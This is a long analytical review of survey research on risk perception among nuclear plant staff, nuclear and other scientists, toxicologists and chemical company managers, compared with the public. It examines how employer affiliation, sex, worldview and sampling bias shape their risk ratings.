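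*Perceived nuclear risk, organizational commitment, and appraisals of management*, a 1995 paper on the same number of workers, suggests a third possibility: trust in top management may influence both perceived risk and commitment, which may have little direct influence on each other. Both were most closely related to what the workers thought of top management. Workers who trusted the managers and were satisfied with them saw the plant as safer and accepted the organisation's goals more readily.

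Trusting a good manager is a reasonable way to judge a danger one cannot check. But the 428 employees of the Finnish plant all had the same top management, so differences in trust among them must have come from what people in different jobs saw of those managers, or from how each person was inclined to see them. The workers also gave all their answers in one questionnaire, filled in at their workplace. A sour mood that day, or worry about who might read the answers, would have shifted all of a person's answers in the same direction.

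The public seems to rely on trust as well. According to *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012), people's acceptance of a radiation risk depends partly on whether they trust the technology's managers and see a direct benefit to themselves. Plant staff know their managers and draw a salary from the plant, so they could rate the risk lower than the public does for much the same reasons.

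Commitment can also make people tolerate a risk without underrating it. Kouabenan, Ngueutsa and Mbaye cite a 1991 study of radiation and fire protection specialists. The specialists knew the dangers of their work but seemed to put up with them because managing danger gave them a professional identity, some satisfaction and a good public image.

### Surveys after Fukushima

*Radiation risk perception* (2014) compares 332 people who were regularly exposed to radiation at work with 1,020 members of the Belgian public. The exposed group saw less risk than the public in nuclear waste and in an accident at a nuclear installation, so this gap persisted after the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. But the exposed group saw significantly more risk in medical X-rays and natural radiation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that most radiation experts also rate X-rays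 and radon as riskier than the public does.

Accurate judgement could explain this pattern, since natural sources and medicine account for nearly all the radiation that most people receive. Employer interest could also explain it, since people in the nuclear industry have a reason to point to other sources of radiation. Hospital staff, whose own work involves X-rays, could help to decide between the two. Stiévenart and Turcanu (2013), in *Risk perception of ionising radiation among hospital personnel*, surveyed 81 doctors, nurses, technicians and physicists at five Belgian hospitals and found that almost half rated the radiation risk in their own workplace as low or very low. However, this question concerned personal risk at work, and a comparison with nuclear staff would need both groups to rate the risk of X-rays to patients.

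In South Korea the main contrast was within the workforce. *A Survey on the Risk Perceptions of Employees in Nuclear Power Plants* (Lee and Park, 2017) collected answers from 473 of 600 staff at four nuclear sites and the operator's headquarters. The industry had recently had scandals over a concealed power failure and forged test certificates. Staff rated five hazards from 1 (very dangerous) to 7 (very safe), and how well they could control each through their own efforts.

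| Hazard | Safety, managers | Safety, other staff | Control, managers | Control, other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation exposure | 4.13 | 3.63 | 6.13 | 5.63 |
| Radioactive release | 4.18 | 3.75 | 5.98 | 5.64 |
| Explosion (core melt) | 4.11 | 3.85 | 5.99 | 5.77 |
| Fire | 3.91 | 3.93 | 5.76 | 5.72 |
| Radioactive waste | 4.80 | 4.06 | 6.32 | 5.80 |

Managers saw less danger than other staff in everything except fire, though the difference was statistically significant only for radiation exposure and waste. (The English abstract says managers perceived more risk, but higher numbers on this scale mean safer, and the Korean text says other staff saw more risk.) Fire is the only hazard on the list that any factory might have, so the managers weren't simply rating everything as safer. They may know more, be further from the danger, or feel more responsible for the plant's reputation.

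Both groups felt highly able to control even a core melt, though controlling one depends on the whole plant and its design. The Korean staff still did not judge the hazards to be safe, as their average safety ratings were near the middle of the scale.

The staff's ratings of a core melt were split. The standard deviation was 2.63, which is possible only if many answers were near the two ends of the seven-point scale. Equal numbers of answers at each point would have given 2.0. Hardly anyone can think a core melt harmless, so the staff probably understood the question in different ways. Lee and Park asked how dangerous each hazard was to people exposed to it, but some respondents may have rated how likely it was to happen.

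A low risk rating need not mean that staff are careless. Rao, Xu and colleagues (2017) surveyed 349 operators at two Chinese plants and found that those who perceived more risk behaved less safely. They interpret perceived risk as a strain that wears operators down, and they found that support from leaders altered its effect. Safe behavior could also lower perceived risk, because operators who follow the procedures have good reason to feel safe.

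French supervisors showed the opposite pattern. In *Safety Climate, Perceived Risk, and Involvement in Safety Management*, Kouabenan, Ngueutsa and Mbaye (2015) asked 63 first-line managers at two nuclear plants about the danger to the people they supervised. Managers who thought harm to their subordinates was more likely and more serious were more involved in managing safety. This link disappeared once the analysis controlled for how seriously the managers thought the company took safety. The electricity company EDF commissioned and funded the study, and one of the three researchers worked in its research division, so managers had some incentive to appear diligent.

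In earlier work by two of the same researchers, staff at a chemical factory and a nuclear plant were less motivated to analyse past accidents for lessons if they felt invulnerable or in control. The effect was weaker for radiation and chemical accidents than for ordinary ones. Even so, it might leave a false sense of control uncorrected, because accident analysis is one of the few sources of feedback for people whose plant has never had a disaster.

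The most recent international data come mostly from people with links to the nuclear industry. *The Perception of Science, Risk and Nuclear Energy* (Gilli, Bull and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,008 completed replies to a questionnaire that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) circulated from November 2022, largely through its own networks. Many questions, including one about risks to the population of the respondent's country, came from a yearly French opinion survey with a representative sample. The NEA's respondents rated risks in general lower than the French public did, and nuclear risks particularly low.

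Two-thirds of the respondents were men, and highly educated people were overrepresented. Within the sample, women and younger people tended to see more risk. Since the respondents gave low ratings to non-nuclear risks too, some of the difference probably comes from their personal characteristics rather than their workplace. Gilli and colleagues call the sample significantly biased and present the results only as pointers for further research.

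Working at a nuclear plant may not fully explain why staff perceive less risk, because people who live nearby do too. *Assessment of Radiation Risk Perception and Interest in Tritiated Water*, a study of a town near Fukushima Daiichi, reports that earlier research found the lowest perceived risk among plant staff and residents within 5 kilometres of a plant. Perceived risk was higher among villagers 5 to 10 kilometres away and highest at 10 to 20 kilometres. The researchers suggest that people close to a plant get more information about it. They may also be more likely to have a relative who works there, and people who fear the plant may have moved away.

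### People who have already left

Selective exit can distort surveys of current staff in a similar way. Suppose a plant hires 100 people, half of whom rate its danger at 4 out of 7 and half at 2, so that the average is 3. If 10 per cent of the worried half and 2 per cent of the other half leave each year, about 17 of the worried and 41 of the others remain after ten years. The average is then

(17 × 4 + 41 × 2) ÷ 58 ≈ 2.6,

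although nobody has changed their mind. The Finnish finding on commitment makes this more than a theoretical worry, since less committed employees are presumably likelier to resign, and they were the ones who thought an accident more likely.

Researchers who question staff only once also can't tell what they believed before they were hired. Comparing newcomers with experienced colleagues, as one Belgian study did, helps but misses the people who left. Researchers would have to question the same recruits repeatedly, including those who resign. If an accident happened elsewhere during such a study, they could also see whether staff revised their ratings. The surveys after Fukushima could not show this without earlier answers from the same people.

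## Nuclear engineers and other scientists on radioactive waste

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for thousands of years, and several countries plan to bury it in repositories deep underground. Researchers have surveyed nuclear professionals, scientists in other fields and the public about this waste. Unlike the surveys of plant staff, these surveys can help show whether nuclear professionals disagree only with the public or also with outside experts.

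Sjöberg (2007) reports in *Risk communication between experts and the public* that most experts on spent fuel think the risks are negligible if people handle it competently and follow the disposal method the experts have developed. Some geologists doubt that anyone can predict how bedrock will behave over thousands of years.

### Nuclear professionals and the public

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *Decidedly Different*, gave people attending an American Nuclear Society meeting a questionnaire drawn from a national survey of the public. It covered the risks of high-level waste, trust in the managers of the waste programme, the costs and benefits of a repository, and the images that people associated with one. The professionals' opinions seemed to differ greatly from the public's on most of these questions. Their images of a repository were so unlike the public's that Flynn and colleagues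 thought the two groups were using vastly different conceptual frameworks.

Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in wording cannot explain the disagreement. But people who attend a professional meeting are probably more committed to nuclear power than the average engineer, and they answered among colleagues. The public was also unusually hostile at the time. Researchers had carried out more than a dozen surveys on high-level waste in about five years, and Slovic, Flynn and Layman called the results "uniformly negative" in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*.

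### Scientists in Colorado and New Mexico

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) adds outside experts to the comparison. The researchers sent a questionnaire to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a general scientific society, who worked in physics, chemistry, geology, biology, medicine or engineering. About two-thirds replied, giving a sample of 1,011. In June 1990 the researchers also telephoned 1,098 randomly chosen households and sent questionnaires to state legislators, business associations and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation.

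Respondents rated the risk at four stages on a scale from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk). They also answered three questions about radiation.

| Group | Producing nuclear energy | Temporary storage | Transport | Permanent storage | Correct answers out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 2.05 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.35 |
| Public | 2.31 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 0.87 |
| Business associations | 2.85 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.87 | 1.46 |
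| Legislators | 2.92 | 2.70 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.41 |
| Scientists | 3.00 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 2.27 |

The scientists saw less risk than the public at every stage, by 0.69 to 0.94 points. For permanent storage, 56 per cent of the public saw extreme risk or a lot of risk, compared with 25 per cent of the scientists. The scientists still wanted the government to act, and rated how critical it was to reduce the risks of radioactive waste at an average of 7.66 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 8.45 for the public. Both groups thought this more urgent than the average of six other hazards, including handguns and coal power.

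Scientific knowledge cannot be the only reason for the scientists' lower risk ratings. Business people and legislators knew much less about radiation than the scientists, but their ratings were nearly as low. Sierra Club members knew about as much as the business people and saw more risk than the public.

Within each group, though, people with more correct answers saw less risk. Each extra correct answer went with a rise of about 0.22 points on the waste scale among the public and 0.30 among the scientists, if the researchers' coefficients are in those units. The scientists' lead of 1.4 correct answers would account for 0.31 to 0.42 points, or between a third and a half, of the average gap of 0.86 across the three waste stages.

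Even this estimate may overstate the role of knowledge. The correct answers were that man-made radiation has not created new species, that natural and man-made radiation have the same effects, and that the body can repair radiation damage. All three are reassuring, so someone who knew little but was relaxed about radiation would tend to score well. A scientist at Sandia National Laboratories helped write the questions. Sandia paid for the survey and works for the Department of Energy, which ran the repository programme.

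### Differences between disciplines and employers

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same respondents. Life scientists saw the greatest risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste, while physicists, chemists and engineers saw less. Life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, wanted stricter environmental management, and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented.

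Differences in training could explain part of the gap in ratings. Biologists know more about what radiation does to cells, and engineers know more about how to keep it from reaching them, so each group may give more weight to the part of the problem it understands. But technical knowledge isn't enough to decide whether it is right to impose a risk without consent, so the life scientists' higher ratings for waste may have come partly from a wider concern about the environment.

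Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. This affiliation effect also occurs in toxicology. Federal organisations include the Department of Energy, so some of the federal scientists may have had a professional interest in the waste programme, although self-selection could produce the same difference.

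Barke and Jenkins-Smith call these differences significant at the 5 per cent level, which in a sample this large need not mean that they were big. The scientists' ratings of permanent storage had a standard deviation of about 1. If, for illustration, 300 of them were life scientists and 700 were not, the smallest significant difference between the two groups would be

1.96 × 1 × √(1/300 + 1/700) ≈ 0.14 points,

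less than a sixth of the 0.90-point gap between scientists and the public. The real differences between disciplines may have been larger than this minimum.

### Laboratory staff and nuclear critics on low doses

If a repository leaked slowly, most of the people affected would probably receive small doses of radiation. Estimates of the harm therefore depend on what small doses do, which is hard to measure. Suppose 1,000 units of radiation cause 100 extra cancers in some population. If harm is proportional to dose, 10 units cause one cancer. If there is a threshold below which radiation does little or no harm, 10 units may cause none. If small doses do more harm per unit than large ones, 10 units might cause three.

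Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, asked two groups which of these relationships was most likely correct, and which the authorities should assume when setting safety standards. One group was 872 scientists and engineers at four American national laboratories, two of which do nuclear weapons research. The other was 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised nuclear programmes. Everyone in both groups had at least a master's degree.

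| Relationship | Most likely correct, laboratories | Most likely correct, Union | For safety standards, laboratories | For safety standards, Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Proportional | 12.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| Disproportionate harm at low doses | 2.6% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 12.3% |

Belief in a threshold was 22.5 percentage points more common among laboratory staff than among the Union's members, but it was the most common answer in both groups. The Union's members had joined an organisation that campaigns on these issues, so the gap between laboratory staff and ordinary outside experts is probably smaller. The two groups also differed in training. The laboratory group was 47 per cent engineers and 4 per cent life scientists, while the Union's was 11 per cent engineers and 29 per cent life scientists.

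The laboratory staff's greater confidence that small doses are harmless did not necessarily reflect better knowledge. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in a 2005 review of the research that, despite remaining uncertainties, the evidence for a proportional relationship between dose and risk had become stronger. Only 12 per cent of the laboratory staff had picked a proportional relationship as the most likely.

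The two groups were more alike in their caution. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53 per cent of the laboratory staff and 50 per cent of the Union's members wanted standards that assumed more harm than they themselves thought likely. After allowing for age, sex, field and values, Barke and colleagues found no sign that group membership affected this extra caution. Among respondents who believed in a threshold, however, life scientists had about twice the odds of wanting the strictest standard.

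Scientists who believed in a threshold were also more likely to choose the strictest standard if they held egalitarian views, and less likely to if they thought society may impose risks on people without their consent. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues more generally that worldviews and values influence scientists, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Values had a limited effect here, since together with age, sex and field they explained less than a fifth of the variation in caution.

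### Why the Swedish experts worried about radon

Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg found that Swedish nuclear-waste experts rated nuclear hazards far lower than the public did but rated radon about the same. The experts had evidently not stopped worrying about radiation in general, since that should have lowered their rating of radon too.

One explanation is that the experts judged their own technology by their attitude to it. Sjöberg found that attitude to nuclear power strongly influences the public's views on waste. In a 2001 survey of Swedish municipalities that were possible sites for a repository, five factors explained about 65 per cent of the variation in residents' attitudes to having one. They were attitude to nuclear power, the perceived risks and benefits of a repository, trust in authorities and experts, trust in science, and a general tendency to rate risks as large or small. The Swedish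 company responsible for disposing of the waste supported the research. Most opponents of a nearby repository also opposed nuclear power, and some may have seen opposing the repository as a way to stop it.

People in the industry have the opposite incentive, because nuclear power has poor prospects without a safe place for its waste. Radon does not threaten their industry, so they can rate its risk without that pressure. They may also have favoured nuclear power before they joined, as Swedish students on technical courses did.

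The other explanation is that the experts were right about both hazards, since radon gives the population a far larger dose than stored waste. Someone who judged by dose alone would rate radon high and waste low, whatever they thought of nuclear power. On this view the public's ratings need explaining, and the American survey suggests a reason. In it, 77 per cent of the scientists but only 18 per cent of the public agreed that natural and man-made radiation have the same effects. People who think man-made radiation is worse will see more danger in waste than in the same dose from radon.

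The dose explanation has two weaknesses. Today's doses from waste are a poor guide to the risk of a leak thousands of years from now, which worries some geologists. And if the Swedish experts were following the doses, they should probably have rated radon higher than the public did, because Sjöberg counts radon among the risks that experts take seriously and many people ignore. The Belgian workers exposed to radiation did rate natural radiation higher than the public did. The Swedish result may depend on whether people rated personal or general risk, since Sjöberg notes that they may think radon dangerous only to others.

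Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking experts and the public to rate the risk of the same radiation dose from radon and from buried waste. Experts who rated the waste as less risky would be favouring their own technology, while members of the public who rated it as more risky would be reacting to the source of the radiation.

### How large the gap is

Flynn and colleagues' nuclear professionals did not answer the same questions as the scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, so their answers do not give a direct measure of the gap between nuclear professionals and outside experts. The 1990 ratings of permanent storage still limit how large it could be. The public averaged 2.26 and the scientists 3.16. Nuclear engineers who saw less risk than the scientists would therefore be 0.90 points closer to the scientists than to the public, whatever their exact average. If the engineers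 had averaged 4, which means "slight risk", the gaps would have been

against the public: 4 − 2.26 = 1.74

against other scientists: 4 − 3.16 = 0.84

so the gap with other scientists would have been about half the gap with the public. An average of 3.5 would have made it about a quarter.

These figures probably slightly understate the gap between the engineers and outside experts. Colorado and New Mexico have large federal nuclear facilities, so some of the 1,011 scientists were probably practitioners themselves, and their answers would have moved the scientists' average closer to the engineers'. The engineers would also differ more from life scientists than from physicists.

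The public may have moved closer to the professionals since then. In the *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025), 72 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, whereas opinion was about evenly split four decades earlier. But people can favour nuclear energy and still worry about its waste. In a poll of 1,000 American adults that a waste-disposal company commissioned, 81 per cent thought a permanent disposal solution should be a national priority (World Nuclear News, *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal*). If the public now sees less risk in waste and the scientists have not changed their minds, the gap between the scientists and outside experts is a larger share of the gap between the scientists and the public than it was in 1990.

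## Toxicologists and chemical company managers

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. They work for companies that make chemicals and drugs, for the agencies that regulate those companies, and for universities. Toxicologists in industry are practitioners because their employers make the substances they judge. University toxicologists have similar training but no product to sell, so they are close to outside experts. Comparing the two groups can show whether practitioners see less risk than people who know the science about equally well. The surveys of nuclear professionals could not show this directly.

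### Toxicologists and the public

In 1988, 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questionnaire about chemicals. The researchers first published the results in 1992, and *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, gives a shorter account. (Neil published the 1992 article as Kraus.) "Chemicals" covered every element and compound, according to Slovic (2006), in *Intuitive Toxicology [United States]*, so it included prescription drugs as well as pesticides.

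The two groups differed most clearly over dose. Toxicologists hold that any substance can do harm in a large enough amount. The Portland residents applied this idea to prescription drugs, but they tended to see chemicals in general as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of them, and fewer than a quarter of a later national sample, recognised that contact with a cancer-causing substance does not make a person likely to get cancer. Three in ten did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten million was too small to worry about. If all of the roughly 250 million Americans at the time had faced that risk, about 25 would have developed cancer as a result.

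The Canadian survey had a better sample of the public. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, compared 150 toxicologists, surveyed by post in 1993, with a representative sample of 1,506 adults interviewed by telephone a year earlier. For 36 of the 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to see a "high risk" to the health of Canadians as a whole. The groups differed similarly when they rated the risk to themselves and their families. Some of the gap came from different beliefs about chemistry. Only 9 per cent of the toxicologists agreed that natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones, compared with 56 per cent of the public.

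*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey sent to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 replied. Of these, 37 per cent worked mainly in private industry, 26 per cent at universities and 17 per cent for government agencies. They rated 29 hazards, and the average rating for a typical hazard was close to "slight risk". But 80 per cent rated cigarette smoking a high risk, and 50 per cent said the same of asbestos. Dioxins, which are toxic by-products of burning and some chemical processes, came next at 20 per cent. Nobody rated food additives, tap water or mercury in dental fillings a high risk.

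The toxicologists evidently did not rate every industrial product as low risk. The evidence from people was strong for smoking and asbestos, because doctors had followed smokers and asbestos workers and counted the deaths. For most of the other chemicals, toxicologists had to rely on animal studies. British toxicologists were more worried about asbestos than their Canadian and European colleagues, by at least 25 percentage points, perhaps because asbestos had killed so many British workers.

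American toxicologists gave similar answers twenty years after the first survey. *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), by STATS, a research group at George Mason University, asked 937 members of the Society of Toxicology to rate the risks of current levels of exposure. Eighty-nine per cent rated smoking a high risk, compared with 9 per cent for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that had recently alarmed parents, and 3 per cent for Teflon. STATS presented the results as an answer to frightening news stories about chemicals, but 55 per cent of the same toxicologists agreed that pesticides were a significant health risk.

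Toxicologists can also rate a chemical's toxicity as low and still object to its use in baby products. The British researchers described a real rubber additive without naming it, and 79 per cent of respondents judged its toxicity low or moderate, but two-thirds thought it unacceptable in the teats of baby bottles. More than a quarter of them would not drink their own tap water if it contained a carcinogen, even at levels too low to concern regulators.

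The gap between toxicologists and the public was still a standard finding in 2026, when *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic*, a paper on warning labels, again described the lay assumption that any exposure to a toxic chemical is harmful. However, only about a third of the toxicologists replied to the Canadian, British and STATS surveys, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. In the Canadian survey, 77 per cent of the toxicologists were men, so some of the gap with the public is due to sex rather than profession.

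### Who doubts the animal tests

To find out whether a chemical causes cancer, toxicologists usually give large doses to rats and mice for about two years and count the tumours. They then have to decide what the result means for people, who are usually exposed to much smaller amounts. In each of the three countries, the researchers asked toxicologists whether they agreed with two statements about this step. The first was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The second was that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

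According to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*, 41 per cent of American toxicologists agreed with the cancer statement and 58 per cent did not. Agreement was lower in industry (22 per cent) than at universities (49 per cent) or in government (53 per cent). Canadian and British toxicologists also differed by employer, but by less.

| Group | Animals' reactions predict humans' | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans |
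|---|---|---|
| Canadian public | 60.3% | 82.3% |
| Canadian toxicologists: universities | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Canadian toxicologists: government | 68.4% | 56.4% |
| Canadian toxicologists: industry | 68.2% | 42.1% |
| British toxicologists: universities | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| British toxicologists: government | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| British toxicologists: industry | 51.7% | 29.7% |

In Britain, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than university toxicologists did, and Neil and colleagues report the same of the Americans. But industry toxicologists became sceptical when a test found cancer. Agreement among the British industry group was 22 points lower for the statement about a test that found cancer than for the one about animal tests in general, while among the university group it was slightly higher.

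A person can consistently trust a test overall and doubt its positive results. Suppose that 10 of every 100 chemicals cause cancer in people, and a test detects 9 of them but also gives a false alarm for 18 of the 90 harmless ones. It classifies 81 of the 100 chemicals correctly (9 dangerous and 72 harmless), but only 9 of the 27 it flags are dangerous, so two out of three positive results are wrong. Many toxicologists believe that animal tests give such false alarms. In the British survey, 86 per cent agreed that the tests overestimate risks to humans because some tumours appear only at high doses, for instance when the dose damages the animal's tissues.

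The argument explains why toxicologists in general gave less weight to a positive result than the public did, but not why the fall was so much larger in industry than at universities.

### The size of the affiliation effect

The difference between industry and university toxicologists on the cancer statement was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The American difference would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 50 people in each group. The Canadian and British differences are less certain. Slovic and colleagues had between 37 and 60 Canadians in each category, and a difference between groups of that size has to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. The British difference would have had to reach about 13. Still, industry toxicologists were the most sceptical in all three countries, which would be unlikely if employers made no difference.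 The effect may be smaller than the first survey suggested, as often happens when researchers repeat a striking result.

The Canadian figures also allow a rough division of the gap between practitioners and the public:

public minus university toxicologists: 82.3 − 58.3 = 24.0 points

university minus industry toxicologists: 58.3 − 42.1 = 16.2 points

On this question, the public differed from industry toxicologists by 40 points and from university toxicologists by about 24. About 60 per cent of the industry gap was therefore common to both groups of toxicologists, and the other 40 per cent was specific to industry. These shares come from a single statement about evidence and could be different for ratings of risk.

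Slovic and colleagues compared the risk ratings of toxicologists in Britain by employer. University toxicologists tended to see the most risk. For six of the 29 hazards, the share who rated the risk moderate or high was more than 15 percentage points higher among university toxicologists than among industry toxicologists. These hazards were alcoholic drinks, prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace, suntanning and nuclear reactors. The share of industry toxicologists who gave these ratings did not exceed that of any other group by as much for any hazard.

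Among British toxicologists, sex made at least as much difference as whether they worked in a university or in industry. Women were more likely than men to give a moderate or high rating to 27 of the 29 hazards, with the widest gaps for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. Women were also more likely, by 10 points or more, to agree that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. The gap between university and industry toxicologists on that question was 9.6 points.

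The affiliation effect does not seem to be simply a sex difference. Women were 38 per cent of the university respondents and 23 per cent of those in industry. If women were 20 points more likely than men to rate a hazard moderate or high, this would put the university group ahead by only 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. Men and women did not differ at all over chemical pollution in the workplace, where university and industry toxicologists were more than 15 points apart.

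The researchers also measured worldviews, or general beliefs about how society should work. Among British toxicologists, the belief most closely linked to higher risk ratings was that people in authority tend to abuse their power, with a correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.12 for the belief that society would have fewer problems if it treated people more equally. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Expressed as a correlation, the affiliation difference on the cancer statement is roughly 0.1 in Britain, 0.16 in Canada and perhaps 0.3 in the United States. So employer, sex and worldview all had modest effects of similar size, and most of the disagreement among toxicologists had other causes.

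Respondents to the British survey saw a summary of four real animal studies of one chemical and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only 8 of the 312 gave the same four verdicts as the American government panel that had evaluated the studies.

### Nineteen managers in one company

Managers have a more direct interest in a chemical company's success than its toxicologists do, and they don't need to know much toxicology. For *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) gave a similar questionnaire to 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers rated the risks of most chemicals as quite small, lower than the British Toxicology Society's members as a whole did and far lower than the Canadian public did.

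When Mertz and colleagues grouped the toxicologists by employer, the managers' views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government and differed from those of university toxicologists. This weakens the idea that industry toxicologists see little danger because of their special training, since managers appear to reach the same view from a different position. It also gives little support to the idea that, at least within a company, people responsible for protection judge a hazard more severely than people who promote it.

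But 19 managers are too few to establish that their views closely resemble those of the 116 or so industry toxicologists. With so few managers, the two groups' answers to a question could differ by more than 20 points without the difference being statistically significant. The managers also all came from one company, whose history and culture may have shaped their answers. The comparison with the public is weaker still, because it compares Britons with Canadians. British toxicologists rated many hazards lower than Canadian toxicologists did, and the British public may also have been less worried than the Canadian public.

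Government toxicologists complicate the result because their views were close to the managers', even though they had no company to defend. But regulators have their own stake in believing that approved chemicals are safe, since thinking otherwise means admitting that the regulations have failed.

### Employers, politics and scientific assumptions

In an earlier American study, *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) asked people who protect workers from chemicals directly about politics. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency responsible for safety at work, had proposed standard rules for identifying carcinogens. Lynn suspected that people's positions in the apparently scientific dispute that followed depended on their politics and their employers. She interviewed 136 occupational physicians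 and industrial hygienists, who monitor and control health hazards in workplaces. She chose them at random, largely from the membership lists of professional associations, in three parts of the country.

Lynn asked whether a substance that conclusively causes tumours in laboratory animals should count as a carcinogen that poses a risk to humans. Sixty-nine per cent of those in government said yes, as did 52 per cent of those at universities, but only 27 per cent of those in industry. She also asked whether carcinogens have a threshold dose. Eighty per cent of those in industry believed that they do, as did most of those at universities, compared with 37 per cent of those in government. Age, region, religion and family background did not explain the differences between the three groups.

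A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 1983 that there was no conclusive biological evidence for or against thresholds. Scientists had to choose an assumption, as they did for small doses of radiation, and people who believed in a threshold could accept higher exposures as safe. Some of the disagreement may also have come from the wording of Lynn's question, which did not distinguish between carcinogens that damage genes and those that do not. In the later British survey, 76 per cent of toxicologists believed in a threshold for carcinogens that do not damage genes, but only 32 per cent did for those that do. Answers to Lynn's question therefore depended partly on which kind a person had in mind.

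Respondents' political views were correlated with their scientific ones. Among those who told Lynn how they had voted in the 1980 presidential election, 31 of 39 Reagan voters believed in thresholds, compared with 18 of 36 Carter voters. Industry scientists were more conservative than the others, and 74 per cent of them had voted for Reagan.

Industry scientists' general views on risk also resembled those of company executives. Lynn repeated a national poll question on whether events such as the Three Mile Island accident and the discovery of buried chemical waste under the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State had led people to exaggerate the risks of advanced technology. Of the corporate executives polled, 88 per cent thought so, as did 82 per cent of the industry scientists Lynn interviewed. Government and university scientists were about evenly divided, as were the members of Congress,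 regulators and general public in the poll. Like the study of the 19 managers, this suggests that scientists in a company tend to see risk as its managers do.

### Interest, knowledge or job choice

Employers' interests predict toxicologists' views of animal tests better than anything else. A company gains when people trust the tests in general, because it relies on them to show that its products are safe. It also gains when people doubt positive results, which can lead to bans or lawsuits. Industry toxicologists in Britain and the United States held this combination of views. Neil and colleagues called it an "affiliation bias" and thought it fed the public's distrust.

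Self-interest explains the hazard ratings less well. If toxicologists defended their employers' products, industry and university toxicologists should have differed most over chemicals that companies sell. They did differ over medicines and workplace pollution, but also over alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors, which are not products of the chemical industry. On pesticides in food, government toxicologists differed most from the university group, giving fewer moderate and high ratings than industry toxicologists did. The ratings look more like those of people who are generally relaxed about risk and happen to work in industry.

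When Lynn went through a list of environmental regulations with industry scientists, very few wanted any of them weakened, although self-interest should have inclined them to. They were surprised at how fiercely the Reagan administration was attacking such rules, and 89 per cent supported reducing cancer risks even if that raised prices. Most wanted the rules that protect employees from risks like cancer to stay as they were, whereas 80 per cent of the government group wanted stricter ones. These answers count against the idea that scientists say whatever saves their employer money. They are still compatible with a milder influence of interest, because a large company that already complies with the rules may have little to gain from abolishing them and a good deal to lose from new ones.

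Companies replied at the time that their scientists wanted good science. The American Industrial Health Council, which companies formed in response to the proposed cancer rules, argued that regulators should separate the scientific assessment of a risk from decisions about what to do, and proposed that a central board of scientists review the government's assessments. Lynn objected that the board would settle political questions in the name of science, because the choice of assumptions affected how much protection people would get. In the British survey, 61 per cent of toxicologists thought that assessing the risk of a chemical is an objective scientific process, but 71 per cent agreed that facts and values often merge when scientists face great uncertainty.

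Nearly half of the toxicologists who answered a STATS survey in 2009 said that the media paid too little attention to studies by private-sector scientists, and only 18 per cent said too much. But they had less trust in industry's own organisations. Of those who gave an opinion, 57 per cent thought that the American Chemistry Council, the chemical companies' trade association, understated the risks of chemicals, and 96 per cent thought that the environmental group Greenpeace overstated them. STATS did not report whether toxicologists in industry viewed the trade association more favourably than those at universities did.

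The lack of a breakdown by employer matters in any survey that reports a profession's average view, because the average depends partly on how many members work in industry. In the American figures on the cancer statement, 22 per cent of those in industry agreed, compared with about 51 per cent of those elsewhere. At those rates, the average would be 44 per cent in a society with a quarter of its members in industry and 29 per cent in one with three-quarters.

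A different explanation is that industry toxicologists know more about how people use chemicals. In Britain they had more experience of testing products, while university toxicologists did more research and had less experience of assessing risks. The toxicologist Dourson argues in a presentation on the profession that people skilled in assessing human health risks work mainly in government, industry and consulting, and much less often at universities. Someone who measures exposures at a factory may be right to worry less about them than a colleague who only sees the effects of large doses on rats.

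This explanation is incomplete, because government toxicologists also assess risks for a living and did not consistently side with industry. In Britain they partly sided with industry, but in the United States and Canada they sided with university toxicologists on the cancer statement, and Lynn's government group was the most cautious of all.

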